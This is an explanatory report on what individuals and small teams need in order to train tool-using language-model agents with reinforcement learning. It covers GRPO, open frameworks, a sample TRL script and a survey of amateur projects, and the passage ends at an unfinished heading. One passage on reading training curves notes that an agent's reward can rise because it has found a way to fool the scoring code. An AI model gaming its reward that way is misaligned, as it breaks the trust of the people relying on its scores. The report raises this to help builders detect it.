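# The expertise and engineering skill needed for amateur agentic reinforcement learning

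## What must an amateur do to train an agent with reinforcement learning?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or a command line, and reading the results until it finishes. Agentic reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to do such tasks, which take many steps. The model attempts a task, a scoring program grades the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The large AI companies now put much of their computing power into this training. In a lecture at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing rose from 5% at the start of 2024 to about 55%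 at the end of 2026. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its first long training on text.

Since early 2025, people outside those companies have also trained agents, starting from models that anyone can download. "Amateur" here means any individual or small team without an AI laboratory's training staff or private infrastructure, and many of these people write software for a living. The number who can succeed matters for AI regulation because most rules apply to a few large developers that a regulator can find and inspect. That approach may still work if a few hundred outsiders can turn a downloaded model into a capable agent, but it would miss most of them if hundreds of thousands can.

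### From a downloaded model to an agent

Amateurs start from an open-weight language model instead of building their own. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model's weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine its output. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose makers also release the training data and code, and lists the main open-weight releases from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in August 2026. The weights are enough for further training, and starting from them saves the amateur most of the expense. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million on the base model for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, and the equivalent of $294,000 on turning that base model into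 R1.

Further training comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone collects tasks with good responses, and the training program teaches the model to imitate those responses by raising the probability of each token (a word or a fragment of one) in them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and a reward function, which may be a few lines of code or another model acting as judge, scores each one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the trade-off. SFT is cheap to run and fairly predictable, but good examples take a lot of labour to gather, and a model trained on a narrow set of them copes badly with anything new. RL needs far less labelled material, but it needs a trustworthy score.

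RL also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, since it can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. In the talk *Training Agentic Reasoners*, Brown (2025), a researcher at the training company Prime Intellect, therefore recommended preparing small models before starting RL. The builder runs the tasks with an existing commercial model to find faults in the scoring, collects example attempts, fine-tunes the small model on them until it can follow the rules of the task, and only then starts RL. Brown's example was a model with 7 billion parameters that learned to play the word game Wordle reasonably well after this preparation, but Brown gave no success rate and no comparison with a run without it.

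DeepSeek's experience suggests that a model doesn't always need a warm-up on examples before RL. Its researchers trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, by RL alone because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese in text that people found hard to read. For R1 itself, the team added a few thousand examples. But R1-Zero started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, so an amateur whose model is a hundredth of that size has less reason to expect success without a warm-up.

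### Answering once and acting many times

R1 learned mostly from problems that end after one response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such problems from an agent's work by the horizon T, the number of decisions in one attempt. In conventional training, as the paper describes it, T is 1. The model sees a prompt, writes a response and receives a reward, and training maximises the average reward. For an agent, T is greater than 1. At each step t, the agent receives an observation that shows only part of the true state of its surroundings, such as one open file out of four hundred. It then chooses an action, either plain text or a tool call, which may change the surroundings and therefore what the agent sees next. Training maximises the expected sum, over all steps, of γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ), where R is the reward for taking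 action aₜ in state sₜ and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Often only one term of that sum is nonzero, because the only reward comes at the end. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the longer the attempt, the harder it is to work out which decisions earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Attempts can be long. Lambert's Cornell lecture included figures from Microsoft AI on a million rollouts (a rollout is one complete attempt, with every tool call and tool result) from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 7 minutes and one turn in mathematics and science, 12 minutes and 13 turns in general tool use, 51 minutes and 89 turns in web research, and 93 minutes and 249 turns in software engineering. Amateurs will usually pick shorter tasks, but the same trend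 applies, and every extra turn uses computing time before the model learns anything from the attempt.

For these reasons, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that multi-turn training is not a simple extension of single-answer training. It also points out that some researchers use "multi-turn" for tasks in which a model answers a single question with access to a tool, which makes results labeled "multi-turn" hard to compare.

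A programmer who has built an agent on a commercial model has already written most of an RL environment, which consists of the tasks, the tools, the surroundings in which the agent acts, and the code that scores it. In Brown's comparison, the program around the model is the environment, the evaluation score is the reward, the prompt is the task, and the model is the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next outputs. Brown described the usual cycle of reading an agent's logs, changing the prompt and testing again as "doing RL by hand".

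### One training step

Suppose an amateur wants to train an agent to repair faulty software. The training program first chooses a task. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 8,000 suitable tasks, drawn from reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each contained a description of the problem, the faulty code and a set of tests that the code fails. For an agent, the training program would copy the code into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that prevents the agent's commands from damaging anything outside it.

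Next the model attempts the same task several times, say eight. These attempts, called rollouts, come from an inference engine, which is software that generates text quickly and is usually separate from the training software. The engine picks each token partly at random, so one attempt might open the right file at once while another runs twenty commands in the wrong folder. The reward function then runs the tests on each result and gives 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

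The scores become useful only by comparison. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method most amateurs meet first, each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, so a success gets more weight when successes are rare. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

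The training program now updates the weights. It raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. To keep one lucky group from changing the model too much, it compares each token's new probability with its probability when the engine generated it, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. The original formula also subtracts a penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. TRL, a widely used free library from Hugging Face, leaves this penalty off by default because, according to its manual page *GRPO Trainer*, several later studies found that training did well without it. TRL also has an option to skip the division by the standard deviation, since that division may bias training according to how hard a question is. The advantages in the example would then be +0.75 and −0.25.

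When the reward comes only at the end of a rollout, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. If a successful repair included twenty pointless commands, training makes those commands more likely too. It separates the useful steps from the rest only gradually, by comparing many rollouts.

Finally, the training program sends the new weights to the inference engine, which would otherwise keep generating with the old ones, and the cycle repeats. R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these cycles, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

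### Why GRPO and R1 opened the door

GRPO simplifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO also uses advantages, but it measures them against the forecast of a second model, the value model or critic, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. GRPO replaces this forecast with the group average. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds heavily to the memory and computation needed. It is also hard to train well when only the last token of a response receives a score.

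GRPO saves memory but needs more attempts at each prompt, because it scores each attempt relative to the others. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, and Shao and colleagues used 64. GRPO also doesn't clearly reach higher scores than PPO. When DeepSeek's researchers compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with one setting at the default used in most open software, but nearly as well once they tuned that setting. GRPO appeals to amateurs because it needs less memory and avoids this tuning.

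GRPO may suit long tasks less well. *GRPO without the maths* (2026), a blog post by a programmer learning the method, notes that the developers of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, went back to PPO with a critic. Their agents' attempts had grown so long that the software had to condense and split them, and the resulting pieces varied too much in number and length to compare easily within a group. An amateur who does the same has to train a second model, the critic, again.

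GRPO had been public since February 2024, but outside work became widespread only after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek published the model's weights and described its short training recipe. RL alone had raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward came from simple rules that checked the final answer and its format, so nobody had to collect human ratings or train a model to judge the answers. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, and Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature* that almost all RL work on language models that year might have been influenced by it in some way.

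Imitations followed quickly. Hugging Face's *Open R1* set out to rebuild the parts of the process that DeepSeek had not released, so that anyone could reproduce it. At the University of California, Berkeley, the doctoral student Jiayi Pan led a team that applied the R1-Zero method to a number puzzle from the television game *Countdown* for less than $30. The Independent's headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, overstated the result. The team had reproduced a training method on one puzzle, and the resulting model was far from a copy of R1.

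R1 was not an agent. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, and its developers had done little RL on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. They wrote that an environment for tool use is "not hard to build", but they had a laboratory's engineers to call on, which an amateur does not.

### The skills the job requires

Hugging Face's shortest example of GRPO is a script of about a dozen lines that specifies a model, a set of mathematics problems and a ready-made reward function. Training a model of half a billion parameters this way takes about a day on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Anyone who can write a little Python can start the script, but a larger model, a new task or a trustworthy result requires other skills.

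| Skill | What the job asks for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Python and Linux | Installing libraries, writing scripts, running jobs on a rented machine | Ordinary programming |
| Environment design | Tasks of suitable difficulty, working tools, a sandbox, a reward that only real success earns | Ordinary code, specialist judgement |
| GPU memory | Fitting the weights, the training data structures and the text in progress onto the hardware | Specialist |
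| Distributed systems | Keeping the trainer and the inference engine in step across several GPUs or machines | Specialist, though familiar to infrastructure engineers |
| Reading training curves | Telling from logged numbers whether the model is learning, stuck or deteriorating | Specialist, learned mostly by practice |
| Experimental statistics | Separate test tasks, repeated runs, margins of error | Routine for scientists, less so for programmers |

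A beginner can do some of the specialist work by following instructions. If the GPU runs out of memory, Hugging Face's manual explains which setting to change, what margin to add and what to switch on if the error persists. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Large models are harder to train. The manual's example for a model of about 70 billion parameters uses five machines with eight GPUs each, with four machines for training and one for generating text.

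Interpreting the training curves is harder to reduce to instructions. TRL logs well over a dozen quantities, including the average reward, the share of groups in which every attempt scored the same, and the proportion of responses cut off at the length limit. The reward can rise because the agent is solving more tasks or because it has found a way to fool the scoring code, and someone has to read the rollouts to tell which.

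Brown argued that builders should concentrate on the task, the behaviour they observe and what their rewards encourage, and leave the lower-level settings to the maintainers of reliable software. Brown works for a company that sells GPU time, so has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but this division of work seems sensible. The amateur would still design the environment, which is the part most specific to each project.

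### Four levels of success

Reports of amateur training often say that it "worked", which can mean very different things:

1. A finished run. The program completes its steps and saves new weights. The model may be no better than before.
2. A held-out gain. The trained model beats the starting model on tasks that the builder used neither for training nor for choosing settings.
3. An agent better than those already available. For its intended job it beats whatever else the builder could have downloaded or rented.
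4. An agent near the frontier. It comes close to the strongest agents of the leading laboratories over a broad range of work.

Someone who knows Python and Linux may be able to complete a training run by following a published recipe. Getting an improvement on held-out tasks also requires a sound environment and some statistics. These two results are easy to confuse. Brown's talk demonstrating Wordle training, for example, displayed a rising reward curve, which shows that the run finished and the score improved, but not how well the model would do on words that weren't in its training data. Training an agent that is better than the available ones is harder still, because the standard changes with every new release. An amateur's best chance of doing so is probably on a narrow task that general-purpose agents handle badly.

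Lambert (2026) wrote in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that within 18 months post-training had gone from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of progress at the frontier. In the Cornell lecture, Lambert said that the resources needed for complete post-training at that standard were rapidly making it less accessible, as had happened with the initial training of models by the beginning of 2023. Lambert thinks this can be solved with a lot of funding and commitment, which universities and non-profits are more likely to have than someone with a rented GPU.

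## What have individuals and small teams built since 2025?

The first outsiders to copy R1's training method chose single-response tasks that a few lines of code can grade. Jiayi Pan's team used multiplication and the *Countdown* puzzle, and published their code as *TinyZero* (Pan, 2025). The code needs one GPU for a model of up to 1.5 billion parameters and two for a model of 3 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to search through possible solutions and check its own work, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model never learned to reason.

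Other small copies appeared within two weeks of R1's release. Hugging Face listed several, including one by Will Brown with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a tutorial by Philipp Schmid, and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Some mainly let people see the mechanism work at home. Brown's, for instance, reproduced "a minimal training curve".

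Open R1, Hugging Face's own attempt, was a much larger project. In the first week, its staff matched DeepSeek's published mathematics scores for six smaller R1 models to within about three points. They also found that generating examples from R1 at a reasonable speed took 32 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre GPUs used in most of the projects below. But the model in Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* learned by imitating 350,000 of R1's worked solutions, so it doesn't show that outsiders could repeat R1's RL. Individuals also used the project's code. In *9 Lessons I Learned While Doing RL Post-Training for LLMs*, kevtimova describes using it to run GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes code, which took some trial and error.

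*Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO*, published in May 2026, describes how a programmer at the software company nilenso trained a model to write code in OCaml, a fairly niche programming language. The programmer had some idea of how to train models, but not enough to make every design decision unaided. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop after training, and the programmer trained it with LoRA on one rented GPU with 48 GB of memory. There was no good OCaml dataset, so the programmer had Claude translate part of an existing collection of programming problems, which gave about 10,000 for training.

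On 1,000 test problems, the share of attempts that compiled rose from two in ten to seven in ten. Correct solutions increased by less, and mostly on easy and medium problems. The test set drew partly on the same collection as the training set, so the results may somewhat overstate the model's ability. Several training runs collapsed, including one that produced only comment markers and another that produced apologies and junk text. The author spent most of the time reading outputs and repairing the reward, even though the model answered in a single turn and used no tools.

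### Agents that look things up

The best-known small agent project is an email assistant from OpenPipe, a company that makes open-source software for training agents. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) describes an agent with three tools, which search an inbox, read a message and return an answer. The inboxes came from the roughly 500,000 emails that became public after the fraud at the energy company Enron. To get questions with known answers, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro batches of 20 emails, asked for questions a user might plausibly ask about them, and filtered out the unrealistic ones. During training, another language model compared the agent's answer with the known answer.

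OpenPipe started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters that answered about 40% of the questions correctly. After training, it answered 96% correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3, the best of the commercial models the team had tried with carefully written prompts. A thousand searches cost $55 with o3, $8 with o4-mini, and roughly $0.80 with the trained model. Training used about $80 of GPU time. Corbitt said the project also took about a week of work by an engineer with "quite a lot of experience" in machine learning and RL, whose wages would far exceed the GPU bill.

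The gain over the starting model is too large to doubt, but the lead over o3 is less certain. According to ZenML's summary of the project, the team tested the agent on 100 questions every 30 steps and trained until that score levelled off. If the 96% comes from those 100 questions, the lead over o3 is six questions, and two equally good agents would differ by that much about one time in ten. The team would also have used the same questions to decide when to stop training. o3 is also a 2025 model, and OpenPipe has since moved its own email example to Qwen 3.6 27B on a hosted service.

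In *Training an Agent with Reinforcement Learning*, tsnewnami reused OpenPipe's software and settings to train an agent that answers questions about code on GitHub. The author evaluates customer-support agents at a software company and had noticed that none of them could search a code repository. Before training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored below 20% on the task, too low for them to learn much, so the author chose a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 50%. Training took two days on one H100 and cost about $90. The trained model answered 86% of the training questions correctly. The author had also set aside 1,000 test questions, but the post doesn't report the trained model's score on them, so it has no test result to support its remark that small trained models beat GPT-5.

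In a similar project, RL improved a model, but it still scored below a simple rule that needed no training. Alshehri (2026), in *Teaching an LLM to Explore*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide which of about ten Wikipedia articles to open before answering a question. Alshehri worked from a MacBook and used Tinker, a hosted service that keeps the model on its own GPUs. Alshehri scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The model scored 0.142 after imitating 450 example attempts, and three RL runs, about 36 hours in all, raised that to 0.172. The simple rule, which opened the article whose title best matched the question and gave that title as the answer, scored 0.246.

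Even the small gain from RL is hard to interpret. Alshehri read the model's answers to the 200 test questions and saw that half the answers described the model's own actions ("Chunk 4 has been opened") instead of answering the question. Alshehri then changed both the reward and the prompt and tested on the same 200 questions again. The new prompt alone might account for some of the improvement.

### Agents that write and run code

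The best-tested individual project is an agent that debugs programs in a language no model could have seen. For *Multi-Turn RL for Code Debugging*, andrewlngdn (2026) invented a small language for querying tables, wrote an interpreter for it, and generated thousands of faulty programs. The agent sees a faulty program and the output it should have produced, then has eight turns to run code, inspect tables, read documentation and submit a repair. The reward is 1 if the repaired program returns the right rows and 0 otherwise.

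The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first imitated 1,593 successful attempts by GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model, and then went through 40 steps of GRPO on two rented A100s, which are older data-centre GPUs. The two stages took about 13.5 hours and cost around $30 at $2 to $2.50 an hour, excluding earlier experiments and the fees for GPT-5-mini.

Training with both stages raised accuracy on simple bugs from 50.5% with the best prompt to 86.1%. Accuracy rose from 12.0% to 70.5% on bugs whose cause lay further up the program, and from 0.6% to 28.2% on programs with several errors. Using both stages worked better than using either alone. Imitation alone reached 56.3%, 40.0% and 7.9% on the three groups, and RL alone reached 78.8%, 54.0% and 14.7%. The 858 test problems used databases that did not appear in training, and andrewlngdn ran the final test once, after choosing the model. Few amateur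 projects are tested this carefully, and the gains are far too large to be due to chance.

A builder who only wanted bugs fixed would probably have done better to pay for GPT-5-mini than to use this agent. GPT-5-mini had solved 95.5% of the problems from which the examples came, though those were not the test problems. The project shows that one person can teach a small model an unfamiliar environment for the price of a meal out, but andrewlngdn doesn't claim that the skill transfers to real programming languages.

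Hugging Face's *How to turn a game into an RL environment the technical intuition* (2026) describes an agent for GeoGuessr, a game in which a player sees a street and guesses where on Earth it is. The agent can turn the camera, zoom, walk along the road and try out guesses on a map. Hugging Face's staff trained a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA for ten hours on four A100s, at a cost of about $100. On 200 held-out locations, it beat GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open-weight models up to a hundred times its size, but lost to Claude Sonnet 5. The trained model and Sonnet 5 had seemed to tie with one attempt per location, and the gap appeared only with four attempts. After training, the model looked around less and usually guessed in one turn, and it was more accurate that way.

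Training an agent for general command-line work is much harder and more expensive. In July 2025 Dan, a solo developer who had previously trained a calculator agent, released *Terminal-Bench-RL*, software for training command-line agents on up to 32 H100s. The announcement included a score of 13.75% on Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, which ranked 19th on the leaderboard. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model achieved that score with a good prompt and good tools. Dan had checked that training ran stably but couldn't afford the £30,000 to £50,000 for a full run. Some readers mistook the score for a training result until another commenter corrected them.

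Another single-developer project did complete the training. Its 14-billion-parameter model, which directs other agents as they explore and write code, rose from 7% to 18.25% on Terminal-Bench, just short of the 19.7% scored by Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters. This may be the most impressive result by an individual on a public test, but the run used 32 H100s, more than most hobbyists can afford.

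### Six attempts to repeat published recipes

All of these builders designed their own projects and could adjust the task until it worked. Reproducing someone else's recipe is a stricter test of whether open code is enough. Wang's *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* documents six such attempts from 2026, including the ones that failed. Wang, a doctoral student in machine-learning systems at Berkeley, had up to eight H100s, so both the skill and the hardware were well above an amateur's.

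| Recipe | Model and GPUs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals (command-line tasks) | 7 billion parameters, 4 H100s | Success rate on set-aside tasks rose from about 15.5% to 51% |
| Echo (a follow-up that also trains the model to predict what its commands return) | 8 billion, 8 H100s | Ordinary GRPO rose from 25.4% to 30.8%; the Echo version crashed at step 23 |
| slime's coding agent | 35 billion, 64 H100s in the official setup | Never started |
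| Polar (repairing real software) | 4 billion, 8 H100s | Ran, but the reward kept oscillating; abandoned |
| tau-bench retail (customer service) | 4 billion, 4 H100s | Rose from 73.9% to 79.1% in the first few steps; paused because each step took 20 minutes |
| Search-R1 (answering questions with a search tool) | 3 billion, 4 H100s | Ran quickly, with a steadily rising curve |

Five of the six recipes ran, and Wang counts two as successes, Endless Terminals and Search-R1. The Endless Terminals model got better at tasks from the automatic generator used in training, but it's unclear whether it got better at command-line work in general. All 192 test tasks came from the same generator as the 2,162 training tasks, and Wang didn't run the harder, independent Terminal-Bench. At eight or nine minutes a step, the 550-step run took about three days on four H100s. For Search-R1, Wang describes the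 shape of the curve but gives no final score.

Most of the other attempts ended with infrastructure problems or missing data. The Echo version crashed when the inference engine failed to resume after a training step. In its only comparable test, at step 14, it scored 27.9% against 24.2% for ordinary GRPO, but a gap that size on 60 tasks is little evidence of an improvement. A full reproduction was impossible because 6,170 of the original 8,770 training tasks are unpublished. The slime recipe needed a commercial sandbox service that Wang didn't have, and it specified a data format without including any data. In the tau-bench run, the GPUs were almost idle while the agent waited for a simulated customer, which was another language model accessed over a slow connection.

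Polar had the most faults. The software couldn't detect stuck agents, weight updates could hang, and memory ran out after about 60 steps. Wang concludes from the whole log that the RL idea can be reproduced and that the infrastructure is the hard part. Most of the attempts fit that conclusion, but Polar is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because Wang's model might not have learned much even if the software had worked. Wang used a model an eighth the size of the original, 293 training tasks instead of 4,500, and a tenth of the original learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights).

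### How far the projects got

None of these projects came close to the frontier. The table compares each one with the four levels of success, using Endless Terminals to represent Wang's log.

| Project | Finished run | Held-out gain | Better than available agents | Near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, Pan | Yes | Probably, on one puzzle | Not an agent | No |
| OCaml, nilenso | Yes, after collapsed runs | Yes, mostly in code that compiles | Not an agent | No |
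| Document search, Alshehri | Yes | Small and uncertain | No, lost to a simple rule | No |
| GitHub questions, tsnewnami | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Email search, Corbitt | Yes | Yes | Probably, in mid-2025 | No |
| Custom-language debugger, andrewlngdn | Yes | Yes, large and well tested | Probably not | No |
| GeoGuessr, Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Beat most, lost to Claude Sonnet 5 | No |
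| 32-billion-parameter terminal agent, Dan | Short tests only | No training result | No | No |
| 14-billion-parameter terminal agent | Yes | Yes, on a public benchmark | No | No |
| Endless Terminals, Wang | Yes | Yes, on the same generator's tasks | Not tested | No |

The email agent has the best claim to the third level. As one would expect of such a project, the task was narrow, the data was realistic, and cost and speed mattered as much as accuracy. An agent that only matches a commercial model is still worth having if it costs a hundredth as much to run.

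### Who the builders were

Few of these people were ordinary hobbyists. At least four of the ten projects came from people who do machine learning for a living or for a doctorate: Pan's team, OpenPipe, Hugging Face's staff and Wang. OpenPipe and Hugging Face also maintain the training software they used, so they could fix bugs in it themselves.

The people who built the OCaml model and the GitHub agent were working programmers with less experience of training models. Both finished their runs, but the OCaml model was not an agent and the GitHub agent has no published test score. The other builders don't give their backgrounds, though their write-ups suggest some skill. andrewlngdn modified the training framework to discard groups in which every attempt scored the same. Dan switched the terminal project's framework twice because of faults in the earlier ones, and Alshehri had to fix a bug in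 how the training data lined up.

These examples are evidence that capable programmers can get a real improvement from a small model on a well-chosen task, and the debugger example suggests that one person can do it with an agent. None of the examples shows someone new to programming getting that far.

### The missing failures

Published projects are a poor guide to how often people succeed, because those who fail have little reason to write about it. Researchers also tend to leave their difficulties out of papers. In introducing a coding agent that five researchers trained by imitation on 32 GPUs, Dettmers (2026) promised to share the "struggles and technical details that usually do not make it into papers".

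Wang's log gives a rough idea of how much selective reporting distorts success rates. Two of Wang's six recipes worked, but if Wang had written up only those two, readers would have seen no failures. The ratio doesn't apply directly to amateurs. Most have less skill and fewer GPUs than Wang, which should lower their success rate, but they can also choose easier tasks than terminal work and software repair.

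Successful projects had failures along the way too. The GeoGuessr project took four training runs with very different results, and Hugging Face says that most of its staff's first design decisions were wrong. The prices in these reports ($30, $80 or $100) generally cover only the run that worked. A newcomer can expect to pay for several failed runs as well, and to spend weeks finding out why they failed.

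A few people publish their failures. Alshehri did, and AlphaNeural's *Can I train a model that beats a frontier model* lists a finance agent's problems, including multi-turn training that never worked. But nobody has counted the attempts. GitHub users had made 552 copies of TinyZero's code eleven days after Pan put it online, and there is no record of how many of them ran it or what results they got.

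## What do open frameworks and community guides do for a beginner?

An RL framework is free software that runs the whole training cycle, from generating rollouts to copying the new weights back to the inference engine, so an amateur doesn't have to write that code. It computes the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. It also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which a crashed run can resume.

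A framework also handles some problems its users have probably never heard of. For instance, the inference engine and the training software do arithmetic slightly differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token, which can make training unstable. According to Hugging Face's manual, TRL corrects for this mismatch by default when it generates text with vLLM, a popular inference engine.

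### Choosing a framework

Beginners have many frameworks to choose from. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) compares nine post-training libraries, and *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) surveys 16 frameworks that supply environments. The eight below are among the best known.

| Framework | What the user gets | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | The whole training loop, including tool calls | One GPU to several machines |
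| Unsloth | TRL's training methods with lower memory use | Usually one GPU |
| ART | A training server that an existing agent program can connect to | A laptop plus any machine with a GPU |
| verifiers | A way to write environments, without a trainer | Depends on the trainer |
| prime-rl | A trainer for verifiers environments | Several GPUs to a cluster |
| verl | A trainer for very large models | Clusters |
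| SkyRL | A trainer and a simple Python interface for environments | Clusters |
| slime | The trainer behind Zhipu's GLM models | Clusters; 64 H100s for its coding-agent example |

TRL is the simplest place to start on one machine. It normally generates a batch of attempts and scores them before training, so part of the hardware is often idle. Hugging Face's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* demonstrates an experimental trainer that can work with an existing coding agent, so the user doesn't have to rebuild the agent inside TRL.

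ART, the software behind OpenPipe's email agent, suits programmers who already have an agent. As Hilton, Corbitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*, the agent program runs on the user's computer and sends its requests to the ART server in the format OpenAI's models use. The user's code gives each finished rollout a reward. The server then pauses generation, trains a LoRA with GRPO, loads it into the inference engine and resumes generation.

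Will Brown's verifiers library, which Prime Intellect now maintains, handles the tasks, the tools, the conversation with the model and the scoring. Training usually happens in prime-rl, which needs a separate inference server.

The cluster frameworks hide much less. Hugging Face rates verl's infrastructure burden as very high because verl needs a separate engine for rollouts and Ray, a system for coordinating work across machines. In return, verl can train models as large as R1. Brown said verl users more or less have to understand its entire architecture. Hugging Face and Brown both make competing software, but Wang's failure to start the slime recipe also suggests that these frameworks are hard to use without a cluster and someone who knows how to run it.

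A popular framework isn't always up to date. In March 2026, torchtune, a PyTorch library, had about 371,000 downloads a month, although its last release was 11 months old. But a beginner who picks the wrong environment framework mostly loses time. Kolavi and colleagues built the same environment in six frameworks and found no fundamental difference in what they could do.

### The lines that matter in a short script

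The script below uses TRL to train an agent that repairs software. The three numbers are TRL's defaults.

```python
from trl import GRPOConfig, GRPOTrainer
from my_project import repair_tasks, RepairSandbox, tests_pass

settings = GRPOConfig(
    num_generations=8,          # attempts at each task
    learning_rate=1e-6,         # size of each change to the weights
    max_completion_length=256,  # limit on one attempt, in tokens
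)

GRPOTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B",
    train_dataset=repair_tasks,         # the tasks
    environment_factory=RepairSandbox,  # the tools and surroundings
    reward_funcs=tests_pass,            # the score
    args=settings,
).train()
```

TRL creates a separate `RepairSandbox` for each attempt and offers the model every public function in it as a tool. It runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. The programmer has to write the three items imported from `my_project`, which will probably be far longer than the script.

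The model needs to solve the tasks sometimes. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* recommends basing the reward on the final result and letting the model work out how to reach it. In Hugging Face's experiments with Wordle and Sudoku, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gave a clearer signal than partial credit. The guide also suggests running a few attempts before training. If a capable model can't outscore random play, the reward probably needs fixing.

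The script doesn't show the batch size, which TRL sets by default to eight attempts per GPU in each update. With a group size of eight attempts per task, a single GPU learns from only one task per update, and the update is wasted if all eight attempts get the same score. Hugging Face's Wordle example instead accumulates 512 attempts, in 128 groups of four, before each update.

The right learning rate varies a lot between projects. TRL's default is 0.000001, but an example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, based on Open R1's recipe for a 7-billion-parameter model, uses a rate 40 times as high. The same example allows up to 32,768 tokens per response, while the default is 256.

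A limit of 256 tokens would be too low for almost any agent, because it covers the whole attempt, including the tool results, and opening one source file could use it up. This mistake is easy to miss because the response lengths that TRL reports leave out the tool results, so an attempt can hit the limit while its reported length looks short. The share of attempts that TRL cut off is the better number to check.

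These are a handful of the almost 180 settings in TRL's GRPO configuration. A beginner can leave most of the others alone at first.

### Borrowing an environment

A programmer can also install an environment that someone else has written. OpenEnv, an open-source framework, gives environments a common interface, so a trainer can start an attempt, pass on the model's actions and read the results in the same way for each one. For example, one command installs the Wordle environment, and the user then writes a short class to connect it to TRL.

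Several websites, called hubs, collect such environments. In May 2026 Kolavi and colleagues counted more than 4,000 on Hugging Face and several thousand more on Prime Intellect's Environments Hub and OpenReward, a similar platform. The hubs use different formats and vocabulary. Kolavi and colleagues found that a single training task could be called a "task", a "split row" or a "JSONL line", depending on the framework.

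Using existing tasks can save a beginner a lot of work, because a task for an agent has many parts. OpenReward hosts a collection called SETA with 1,376 command-line tasks. Each comes with instructions, the files the agent will work on, tests to run afterwards and weights for combining the test results into a score. Even at one task an hour, writing them all would take one person about eight months of full-time work.

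A beginner who borrows an environment still has to host it. A training step with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks may need 512 copies of the environment at once, but Hugging Face's free hosting supports about 128. The usual solution is to run the environment elsewhere. Kolavi and colleagues report tests in which a server with eight processor cores handled 2,048 simple sessions. The sandboxes that run an agent's commands need additional computing power.

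A borrowed environment is mainly useful to someone who wants to learn the method or train a general skill. It helps less with the unusual tasks where amateurs have the best chance of beating existing agents. A working environment also doesn't guarantee a good agent. After training in the Wordle environment, Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter model made better guesses but still couldn't win consistently.

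### What the guides teach

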